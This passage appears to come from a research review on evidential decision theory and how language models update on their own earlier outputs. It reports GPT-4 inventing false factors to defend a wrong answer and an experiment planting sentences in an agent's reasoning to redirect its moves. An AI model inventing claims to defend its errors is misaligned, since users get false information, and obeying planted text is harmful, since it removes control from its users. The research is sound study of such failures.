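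Their own method won 81% of games in the same puzzle. It first sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict the environment's random events. It then replaces each recording's reward with its group's average. In the gambling game, each group could consist of the recordings with the same action, and the new label would then be E[U | a]. An engineer who asks for the highest label gets the action EDT would choose. So in this game, at least, repairing the method brings it closer to evidential decision theory.

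### Judging a first move by other people's later moves

Comparing actions by their expected value removes the problem with luck, but another problem remains when a task takes several moves, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. A model has this problem when it judges an action by how the agents in its training data would have followed it up, rather than how the model itself would.

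They demonstrate it with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win a reward of 1. If the first card is a heart, the player wins the same reward with probability 1/2, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence wins nothing. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the training data come from players who chose every card at random. A player who opened with a diamond won only by happening to choose two more, so P(reward | diamond) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For a player who opened with a heart, P(reward | heart) = 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

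P(diamond | reward) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

A model that conditions on winning therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. This accurately reflects the recorded players, because most of the winners opened with a heart.

The predicted win rate is a poor guide for the model because it assumes random play after the opening, and the model would not play at random. After a first diamond, the only way to win is with two more diamonds, so a model that conditions on winning plays them with certainty. Opening with a diamond would therefore win every time, but the model predicts a win rate of 1/4 for that opening. The model opens with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins all of them, and it wins half of the remaining 2/3, so its overall win rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

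A program that compares expected values does even worse. It calculates 1/4 for the diamond and 1/2 for the heart, so it always opens with the heart and wins half of its games. If it had started with a diamond, it too would have continued correctly, since a second diamond then has an expected value of 1/2 and a heart has 0. So following EDT with a model of other people's behaviour does not prevent this error.

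Adding a few good players to the data changes little. If one player in a hundred always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random, P(reward | diamond) rises only from 0.25 to about 0.26, because a player who opens with a diamond is still about 98% likely to be one of the random ones. Douglas and colleagues compare this with auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model draws a false conclusion about the world from its own action. Here the false conclusion is about who will choose the model's later actions. The researchers expect such a model to be too cautious and to avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. For example, a chess program that learned from beginners' games would undervalue a sacrifice that beginners rarely know how to follow up.

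One remedy is to plan backwards. After two diamonds, the best third card is a diamond, which is certain to win. So a second diamond is worth 1 to a player who will choose the third card well, and the first diamond is worth 1 by the same reasoning. The program still uses the model to predict how the game responds, but it works out its own later moves instead of predicting them from the recordings.

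### The five-and-ten problem

The errors with luck and later moves both come from learning from recordings of other people. A program that learns from its own experience can have a different problem, which is that it has no data on actions it never takes.

Researchers who study the foundations of agency describe a five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose the agent's model predicts that it would get nothing if it took the $10 note. The agent takes the $5 note and receives $5, as the model predicted. If this happens every day, all the predictions the agent tests are correct, but it never tests its prediction about the $10 note, and that mistake costs it $5 a day.

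P(x | a) equals P(x, a) / P(a), so if the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, calculating the conditional probability for that action means dividing by zero, and no value is right or wrong. The problem first came up for agents that reason by logical proof about their own programs. If such an agent takes the five, the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in ordinary logic, simply because the agent doesn't take the ten. An agent that relied on that statement to make its choice would have a valid proof of it, but the statement would still be a bad reason to take the five.

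The same problem appears in game theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) reviews results by Kalai and Lehrer on agents that learn by Bayes' rule while playing one another. Under suitable conditions, these agents learn to predict correctly everything that actually happens. But an agent that is wrongly convinced that any change in its behaviour would end in disaster never tries one, so it never discovers its mistake and can keep a poor strategy forever.

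The standard remedy is random exploration, in which the agent occasionally picks an action at random, say in one choice out of every hundred. With two notes on offer, it then takes the ten about once in every 200 choices, and the first time it does so it finds that the ten is worth $10. Everitt and colleagues instead require the model to give every action a small positive probability. This prevents the division by zero, but the prediction for an untried action can still be badly wrong, so somebody has to try the action. That is a serious drawback when one bad choice could be a disaster.

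Exploration also affects what the agent learns. A random choice has no connection to any hidden variable, like the coin that decided who petted the kitten. If an agent estimates E[U | a] only from its random choices, it estimates the effects of its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that cannot foresee the random choice will fill the opaque box equally often before either choice, so the agent learns that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. It still picks the action with the best conditional expectation, but it takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. If it also learns from its deliberate choices, its data will include the correlation between those choices and the prediction.

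### Should an agent count its plans as evidence?

The simplest form of EDT covers a single decision. Everitt and colleagues extended it to an agent that acts, observes the result, and acts again. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. When the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes that it will also follow that policy later, so it would give three diamonds their true value in the card game. But they found two ways to decide what counts as evidence. An *action-evidential* agent predicts the next observation x from only the history h and the action a it is about to take, using P(x | h, a). A *policy-evidential* agent also takes into account what it would do later, using P(x | h, π), where π is its whole policy.

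These two agents disagree in an extended version of the kitten problem. A man has the parasite with probability 1/2. For a fee worth 4, a doctor will make sure that he is free of it. If he doesn't see the doctor, he will certainly meet a kitten if he is healthy, and will meet one with probability 0.2 if he is infected. Leaving the parasite untreated reduces his payoff by 10. As before, infected people pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, so they disagree only about whether he should see the doctor.

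Suppose the man is action-evidential. Staying away from the doctor tells him nothing about his health. With probability 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4 he is infected and meets no kitten. With probability 0.6 he meets a kitten and leaves it alone, and his chance of being infected is then only 1/21. Staying away is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1/21 × (−10) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3.

Since the doctor costs only 4, he goes.

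Suppose instead that he is policy-evidential. Healthy people usually leave kittens alone, so he treats his plan to do the same as evidence that he is healthy, even before any kitten has appeared. Three cases fit his plan: he is healthy and ignores a kitten (probability 0.40), he is infected and ignores a kitten (0.02), or he is infected and meets no kitten (0.20). He is infected in 0.22 / 0.62 = 11/31 of these cases, so staying away is worth −110/31, or about −3.5, and he stays at home.

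The figure of 0.20 depends on a detail of the formal model: the man makes a second yes-or-no choice even when there is no kitten and the choice does nothing. Half of the infected people who meet no kitten choose "yes", so they do not fit his plan. Without this idle choice, the figure would be 0.40, and he would go to the doctor. But the disagreement can arise without the idle choice if the man treats "I would ignore a kitten" as a fact about his character. Then only 20% of people like him are infected, and staying at home is worth −2.

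Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions coincide for a causal agent, because an intervention gives no evidence about the hidden variable, whether the agent has already made it or only plans to. But a causal agent has other problems when it decides over several steps. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and before it makes its forecast, someone offers the agent a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent will pay $300,000 to sign, because it knows that it would otherwise take both boxes, while with the contract it will take one and the predictor will foresee this. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract because it takes one box anyway.

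But evidential agents will turn down free information. An evidential agent who is offered a look inside the opaque box before choosing will refuse. Once she had seen the contents, her choice would no longer be evidence about them and she would take both boxes, so she expects $501,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much the agent ends up with. By that standard, EDT fails in the kitten case and CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

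### An agent that predicts itself as part of the world

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, take the evidential approach much further. In most theories of learning agents, an agent is uncertain about its environment but stands outside it. Their agent is uncertain about which *universe* it lives in, where a universe is a full description of how the agent itself acts and of how everything else behaves, including other agents. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe is the real one. If λ is a universe and w(λ | h) is its probability given the history h, then after action a the probability becomes

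w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is the average of this over all universes. The agent then predicts what it will observe using the updated probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to these predictions. This is the action-evidential version of EDT.

An example with two universes shows how this can lead to cooperation. Two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability 0.9 in a friendly universe and 0.1 in a hostile one, and the agent initially considers the two universes equally likely. One copy's move doesn't affect the other's in either universe.

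If the agent cooperates, its probability for the friendly universe rises to 0.9. The chance that its copy cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. So it expects a payoff of 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 from cooperating and 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36 from defecting, and it cooperates. An agent that did not treat its own move as evidence would put the chance that its copy cooperates at 0.5 in either case, expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and defect.

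This result depends entirely on the agent's uncertainty about which of these two universes it is in. If it knew, its move would give it no evidence about its copy, and it would defect in either one.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links between agents are common, because several AI systems may come from the same base model and separate agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same task. They also argue more generally that an agent following Occam's razor gives a higher initial probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. They prove that an agent with a standard mathematical form of this prior will always treat its own policy as carrying some information about its environment. They do not show that the link is always strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.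 With the payoffs above, cooperation is worthwhile only if the agent expects the other player to match its move more than 75% of the time.

Meulemans and colleagues' main result is that when many such agents play repeatedly, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Ordinary Bayesian agents, which do not treat their own moves as evidence about the others, instead approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Two copies of the same agent can cooperate in a subjective embedded equilibrium, although the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

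The result rests on several assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent must give the true universe some probability from the start. This is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the probabilities it started with. If a designer adds the agent's actual behaviour to its list of hypotheses, the agent's beliefs change, and its behaviour may change too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictors solve this problem, but these are mathematical ideals, not usable programs. The agent must also give every action some probability, and its initial beliefs must link its own behaviour to that of others. Meulemans and colleagues show that without this link, the agent acts just like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

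They also chose the evidential rule rather than deriving it. They say they could have used a causal rule, but preferred the evidential one partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. So the theory shows what follows if a self-predicting agent chooses evidentially, but it doesn't show that a self-predicting agent has to choose that way.

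The five-and-ten problem also remains. The agents' predictions become accurate for what actually happens, but an agent that always cooperates never sees what would have happened if it had defected. It may cooperate because it correctly believes its copy would have defected too, or because of a false belief that it never tests. This is why the equilibrium is called subjective. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under additional conditions, agents in repeated games also approach an equilibrium based on the true links between them.

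### What carries over to a chatbot

A deployed chatbot computes a probability for each possible next token, and the sampler draws one. This loop never predicts and compares the consequences of different tokens. The chatbot therefore doesn't maximise E[U | a], and results about agents that do so don't apply to it directly.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest their agents as an idealised model of current AI systems, because both predict a single sequence that contains actions as well as observations. The comparison works for prediction but is weaker for choice. Their ideal agent predicts its own next action, ρ(a | h), but chooses the action with the best expected result, whereas a chatbot samples its output from the corresponding prediction. If the agent in the two-universe example sampled its move from its own prediction, it would cooperate half of the time, because it initially gives cooperation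 a probability of 0.5. The expected payoffs of 1.64 and 1.36 would not affect its choice.

A chatbot is more like an outcome-conditioned model. Beginning a prompt by announcing a correct solution by an expert is roughly like conditioning a Decision Transformer on a high reward, and it may have the same weaknesses. For example, a model that continues the memoir of an investor who became very rich may have him make reckless bets, because many people who write such memoirs were lucky. Douglas and colleagues suggest that predictor-policy incoherence might help explain why language models need carefully written prompts, but they tested only small networks that played simple games.

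Developers can also add the missing comparison by writing a program that has the model propose several actions, asks it to predict the result of each, and carries out the one with the best prediction. The program then follows EDT with the model's probabilities, though the model itself still only predicts text. The model could also make the comparison in its own reasoning before it answers, for instance by writing that people who take one box usually end up rich, so it should take one box. Its choice would then follow from the argument it happened to write, and with different sampling on another run it might write that the money is already in the box, so it should take both.

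## Do errors in a model's own output lead to more errors?

A large language model may make mistakes in the reasoning it writes before its answer. To measure how much one mistake leads to others, researchers mainly change what the model appears to have written and check how well it continues.

To test whether errors lead to more errors, researchers have to change the model's earlier output themselves, because a hard question makes both early and late mistakes more likely. An answer can therefore contain both without the early mistake causing the later one. Mistakes also accumulate in long answers even when they are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, whatever it wrote before, has only about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake.

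### Defending a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities. They chose the questions so that a model that answered wrongly would have to invent something specific to defend its answer. For example, a model that said a prime number wasn't prime would have to invent a factor.

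ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. ChatGPT was right about 40% of the time and GPT-4 about 17%. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. The researchers then asked about each false claim separately in a new session, without the earlier answer in the context. For instance, they asked whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucinations" for false claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but can recognise as false when asked about them separately.

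The new session shows that ignorance does not explain these claims. Auto-suggestive delusion could explain them, since a person who writes "No, it isn't prime" has usually found a factor. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that training teaches models to continue a text consistently, which they could do without concluding anything about the number. The experiment also never changed the first word. In the main test the models always produced their most probable token, so GPT-4 may have favored "No" before it wrote anything, and the same bias may have produced the false factor. To measure the effect of the word itself, the researchers would have had to write "Yes" for the model and let it continue.

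Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated mistakes on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. An early mistake in the reasoning now led to later errors, as the premature "No" had before.

### How one mistake could lead to another

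A model might trust its earlier answer as if an informed author had written it, which is auto-suggestive delusion. Or it might notice that the answer is wrong, infer that the author is careless, and continue as a careless author would. Both are forms of evidential updating, the first about the question and the second about the author. A model might also copy the earlier text or stay close to it without inferring anything from it, which psychologists call anchoring when people do it. Later errors might also come from the length of the context, since models tend to do worse as it grows, whatever it contains. These explanations lead to different predictions.

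| What the model does | The same question again | A new question |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts its earlier answer | Repeats that answer | Is as accurate as before |
| Infers that the author is careless | Makes mistakes, not always the same one | Makes more mistakes |
| Copies or anchors | Gives the same or a similar answer, right or wrong | Copies whatever still fits |
| Loses track of a long context | Makes more mistakes, even after correct answers | Makes more mistakes, even after correct answers |

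### New mistakes on new questions

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and replies with the new total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

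They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from the length of the conversation. Smaller models did lose accuracy, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, appeared in the largest models too.

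The two histories were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. Copying an earlier answer is also an unlikely explanation, because each turn requires a new sum. Larger models handled long conversations better but still showed self-conditioning. This would be expected if self-conditioning comes from predicting text well, since a better predictor is better at continuing a text in the manner of its author. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to the way a model's personality drifts during a conversation, in this case towards "a personality that makes errors".

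They also relate it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its context. Wrong totals are, in effect, examples of a task in which the reply need not match the sum. A model that learned this looser rule would make the same mistakes as one that inferred a careless author. Asking for the capital of a country could distinguish the two, because a careless author should also get capitals wrong, whereas a rule about sums wouldn't affect the answer.

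Self-conditioning may also affect agents in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for instance because an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But nobody had altered the agents' histories in those runs, so some agents may have repeated a mistake because the task was hard.

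### The same mistake on the same question

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied how a wrong answer earlier in the conversation affects a model's next answer to the same question. They gave seven small open models the four-option, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Before asking for an answer, they inserted turns in which the assistant gave the same wrong option two, five or ten times. In another condition, the user suggested the wrong option once. They then counted how often a model's wrong answers matched the planted one.

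| Wrong answers that match the planted one | Assistant gave it twice | Assistant gave it ten times | User suggested it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 75% | 89% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 94% | 47% |

The planted option was picked at random from the three wrong ones, so about 33% of wrong answers would match it if it had no influence. By this measure, Gemma 2 2B almost ignored a single suggestion from the user, but it repeated the assistant's answer nearly every time once that answer had appeared often enough. If the model had only become less accurate, its mistakes would have been spread over all three wrong options.

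Correct answers had a similar effect. Nam and colleagues showed three commercial models a correct solution to a programming problem and then asked for a solution 50 times. On one of the five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs when it had seen no solution, but wrote the same program all 50 times after five earlier turns with the sample solution. On open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from about 49 different replies in 50 to about 8 after it had seen one of its own replies five times. These contexts contained no mistakes from which a model could infer carelessness, so copying or anchoring explains the results better. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that snowballing happens because models learn which pieces of text go together, and repeating a wrong answer strengthens the association with it.

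Copying an earlier answer can be a correct prediction. An assistant that has given the same answer to the same question five times will probably give it a sixth time, so a good predictor of transcripts should repeat that answer, even if it would have answered differently without the earlier ones.

A new mistake can also resemble an old one without repeating it verbatim. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, a failed attempt might be (6 − 1) × 4 + 3 = 23. A second attempt, (6 − 1) × 3 + 4 = 19, only swaps the 3 and the 4, while the solution, 6 / (1 − 3/4), has a different structure. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, and the distance between two trees is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The models' new attempts were closer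 to a failed attempt when it was in the context than when it wasn't. Anchoring would explain this resemblance, whereas an inference that whoever wrote the failed attempt is careless would not.

Models also repeat themselves in games of chance. In the experiment by Schmied and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 2 model kept choosing the lever that appeared most often in its history. Unlike the imitator in the bandit simulation, it had no reason to think an expert had made the pulls, because the prompt described them only as what the model had "tried/seen" so far. This makes plain copying a more likely explanation, though a model with the delusion would overlook the fact that the pulls were its own. A clearer test would be to tell the model that a random process had made the pulls. A copier would still repeat them, even though they would no longer be evidence of knowledge.

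The largest Gemma 2 model, by contrast, did respond to rewards, but it tried too few levers and could miss the best one. It usually chose the most rewarding lever among those already tried, and it became less certain of its choice as one lever was repeated more often in the context. When the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models played for themselves with ten levers, they had tried only six or seven on average after 50 moves, and hardly any of those were new after the first ten moves.

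### Does it matter who made the mistake?

A user who writes "I think the answer is 12" may know something the model doesn't, but the model's own guess of 12 gives it no new information. A model that treated its own actions as interventions would therefore be influenced only by the user's mistakes, while a model with auto-suggestive delusion would also be influenced by its own.

Nam and colleagues tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to mistakes in the assistant's earlier turns and to mistakes suggested by the user. In programming, accuracy fell by an average of 36% when the mistake was the assistant's and 45% when it was the user's. In questions about shapes and their intersections, it fell by 37% and 39%, respectively. They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 56 controversial claims on issues such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their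 employees. The models normally departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time, but they did so in 28% of replies after the assistant had apparently taken the opposite position and in 18% after the user had.

So the models gave text in their own turns about as much weight as text from the user, and sometimes more. The delusion predicts this, but so do copying and anchoring, because neither depends on who wrote the text. The comparison is also uneven, at least in the programming test, where the assistant's mistake appeared in five turns and the user's in only one. Nam and colleagues found that the effect generally grew with repetition.

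In *Contextual Drag*, the mistakes shown to each model mostly came from other models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 8 tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, predicting the inputs of programs, and puzzles. They selected problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, gave each model one or two failed solutions, and told it to check them before writing its own. In mathematics, most open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. On ten problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 16 attempts at each, Nemotron-32B fell from 84% to 68% when given one failed solution, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4. A few small models improved slightly on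 one set.

GPT-OSS-20B wrote none of the failed solutions, which all appeared in its prompt as drafts to check. Its large drop in accuracy was therefore a response to observations, not a result of confusion about its own actions. But when Cheng and colleagues had the model repeatedly revise its own solutions, its accuracy also declined with each round. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved accuracy. The model could not determine whether its last solution was right, so some of the decline during revision may come from abandoning correct answers.

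### When the model knows that the answer was wrong

Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect in the prompt and warned the model not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the new attempts at the Game of 24 still resembled the failed ones. Trust in the draft cannot explain this, because a model that merely trusts earlier answers should stop doing so once it learns they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring in people, whose estimates can stay close to a number they know is irrelevant.

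The researchers also looked separately at attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. In these cases, Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved only about 29% of the AIME problems, against 52% without a draft, even though counting only attempts with a correct verdict should have raised its score. Training this model to start over after rejecting a draft raised its overall score with a wrong draft from 18% to 41%, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

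Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were as accurate on turn 100 when all of their earlier totals were wrong as when none were. One possible reason they give is that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. They also found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from leading to more errors. Asking models to recheck their previous total did not stop this either. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 models at first but used up their context, and the reasoning Qwen3 models often made mistakes in the check.

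Yet Qwen3-32B also reasoned at length in Cheng and colleagues' study, and one failed solution reduced its score on the AIME problems from 65% to 41%. The results may differ because the models used the earlier text differently. In the adding task a model could ignore its old totals, but Cheng and colleagues told the models to go through the draft step by step, which brought its ideas into their own reasoning. So reasoning may help mainly when the model uses it to solve the problem again independently.

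Nam and colleagues' results make reinforcement learning alone a less likely explanation. Rewarding small models for correct answers to ordinary questions did little to protect them from wrong answers in earlier turns. Adding such wrong answers to the training questions helped much more. With three wrong answers planted in earlier turns, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 43% on social reasoning before training, 46% after training on ordinary questions, and 63% after training with planted wrong answers.

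### One false step in the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of reasoning that had led Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In school mathematics they might change a 2 to a 7, and in other subjects they might insert a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The model could ignore the false step, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

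Across more than 21,000 continuations, Gemma followed the false step to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on MMLU, and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. An AI judge sorted the continuations, but its split between those that ignored the step and those that corrected it is unreliable because it depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. The wording did not affect the share that ended in a wrong answer, and two human annotators agreed completely on which of 500 sampled continuations ended in one.

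Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation they could explain to difficulty, measured by the model's usual accuracy. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 4% of cases on school mathematics but 65% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The kind of error also seems to matter, because misleading sentences led to wrong answers in at most 24% of cases on the same arithmetic task. A changed number enters the next calculation directly, so the model may follow it just by continuing the calculation.

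The effect of difficulty fits the theory of auto-suggestive delusion, which predicts little harm when the observations determine the answer. But a model that copies only when unsure would behave the same way. Nam and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how reliably a model solved a problem at first and how well it did after seeing wrong answers, and this correlation generally weakened as the model saw more of them. Jia and Mu changed a single step among correct ones, so the repetition of wrong answers may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

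A planted sentence can also redirect an agent. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze at each step and reasoned before choosing one of four directions. The researchers interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct, and made it choose immediately. When the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it was going to make, it always switched to the planted one. At 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption alone explains little of the effect.

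A second experiment combined the maze from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move that matched the maze only 0.13 to 0.17.

In both experiments the model had to choose immediately, so it had no chance to notice and correct the problem. Acting on the conclusion of one's reasoning is also normally sensible, so the model could switch moves without inferring anything about the author. It may not have changed its view of the maze either. In unedited reasoning, its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its answers to six questions about the maze, such as whether it held the key, switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. These answers did not include its beliefs about which move was best.

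The unedited reasoning also suggests that planted text may have more influence than the sentences a model writes for itself, because a planted conclusion can give the model a new preference, while its own conclusions usually express one it already has. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions in which the model stated its choice during its reasoning. In nearly all of them, its preference had settled before it did so, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

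## What do models infer about themselves from what they have said?

A statement is evidence about its speaker as well as its subject. If someone calls chess a sport, we learn a little about chess and also something about how she uses the word "sport". A language model may likewise infer things from its earlier output about the speaker whose words it is producing, such as what that speaker thinks and whether it meant what it said. The hidden variable θ is now a fact about the speaker, rather than the location of a prize as in the two-box game.

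This makes it harder to say when a model is wrong to update on its own outputs. A model that opens a box at random can't move the prize. But when a model plays a character whose opinions nobody has decided, the character's first answer helps to settle what it thinks, just as the player's choice settled where the magician put the prize. The character's later answers ought to fit the first one for that reason.

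### A yes to one question and the answer to another

Armstrong defines *self-commitment* as the shift that a model's own answer to one question causes in its later answer to a different question. To measure it, he chose 120 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and wrote six yes-or-no questions about each. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs per entity, so there were 3,600 pairs in all.

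In the main version of the experiment, Armstrong used an opening instruction (the system prompt) to tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. He then asked the first question, wrote the answer into the model's turn himself, and asked the second question. He ran each pair of questions once with "Yes" as the first answer and once with "No", so the two conversations differed in only one token.

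Any difference in the second answer must therefore come from the first. Armstrong measures the second answer by its log-odds,

ℓ = log [P(Yes) / P(No)],

and defines the *coupling* of two questions as

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No).

For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after a first "Yes" and 0.4 after a first "No", the coupling is 0.405 − (−0.405) = 0.81. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to answer "Yes" after a first "Yes" than after a first "No", and a negative coupling means the reverse.

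Armstrong tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In 21 of them, switching the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the change was still 12 points.

The effect is uneven, which the averages don't show. In about two-thirds of the pairs in the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its second answer with at least 99% probability when asked that question alone. Log-odds magnify changes in probability near 1, so a move from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as a coupling of 2.3 although the answer hardly ever changes.

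### Why copying is a weaker explanation here

A model that has said "12" can repeat it by copying, without inferring anything. There is less to copy when the next question is different, because an answer to "Is chess a sport?" does not answer "Is chess dangerous?". A model could still copy the word "Yes", but that would make every coupling between answers positive. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most couplings were negative.

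Copying may well explain the results for Qwen3-0.6B, in which every coupling was positive and very large. The three base models also had mostly positive couplings, in 63% to 93% of pairs. In the other models, the second answer depended on how the model represented the relation between the two questions.

Negative couplings might come from sensible inferences. For example, a respondent who says that a tomato is a fruit is probably less likely to call it a vegetable. But Armstrong also looked inside the models, and his findings there don't look much like a chain of inferences.

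At each token, a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, that it can use when processing later tokens. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" and called the result the question's commitment direction. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model. The relationship remained after correcting for similarity in the questions' wording.

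He then averaged the directions over many questions to get one direction for each model, shared across topics. When he replaced the activations' component along this direction with a typical value, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even when he looked separately at pairs where the model was sure and pairs where it was unsure. Doing the same with a random direction left most or all of the coupling. So largely the same activations carry "yes, chess is a sport" and "yes, a penguin is cute" to the next question.

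A shared signal of this kind may represent little more than "the last answer was yes". Armstrong reports that removing the direction also changed some answers to questions asked alone, so it carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. When he left the first token of the conversation untouched, which reduced the side effects, most of the models kept the same answer to over 90% of such questions, but Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 60%.

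Questions differ mainly in how the second answer responds to the signal. Pushing the activations towards "Yes" moved the second answer towards "No" for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, and for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions.

It happened for 96% of questions in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of those base models. When this model played a survey respondent, 12% of its couplings were positive, but when Armstrong changed the system prompt to say that it was a helpful assistant, 81% were. Under the assistant prompt, the same ten attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) pushed the second answer in the opposite direction. In the five other models he tested in both roles, the share of positive couplings changed by only about 2 to 17 percentage points.

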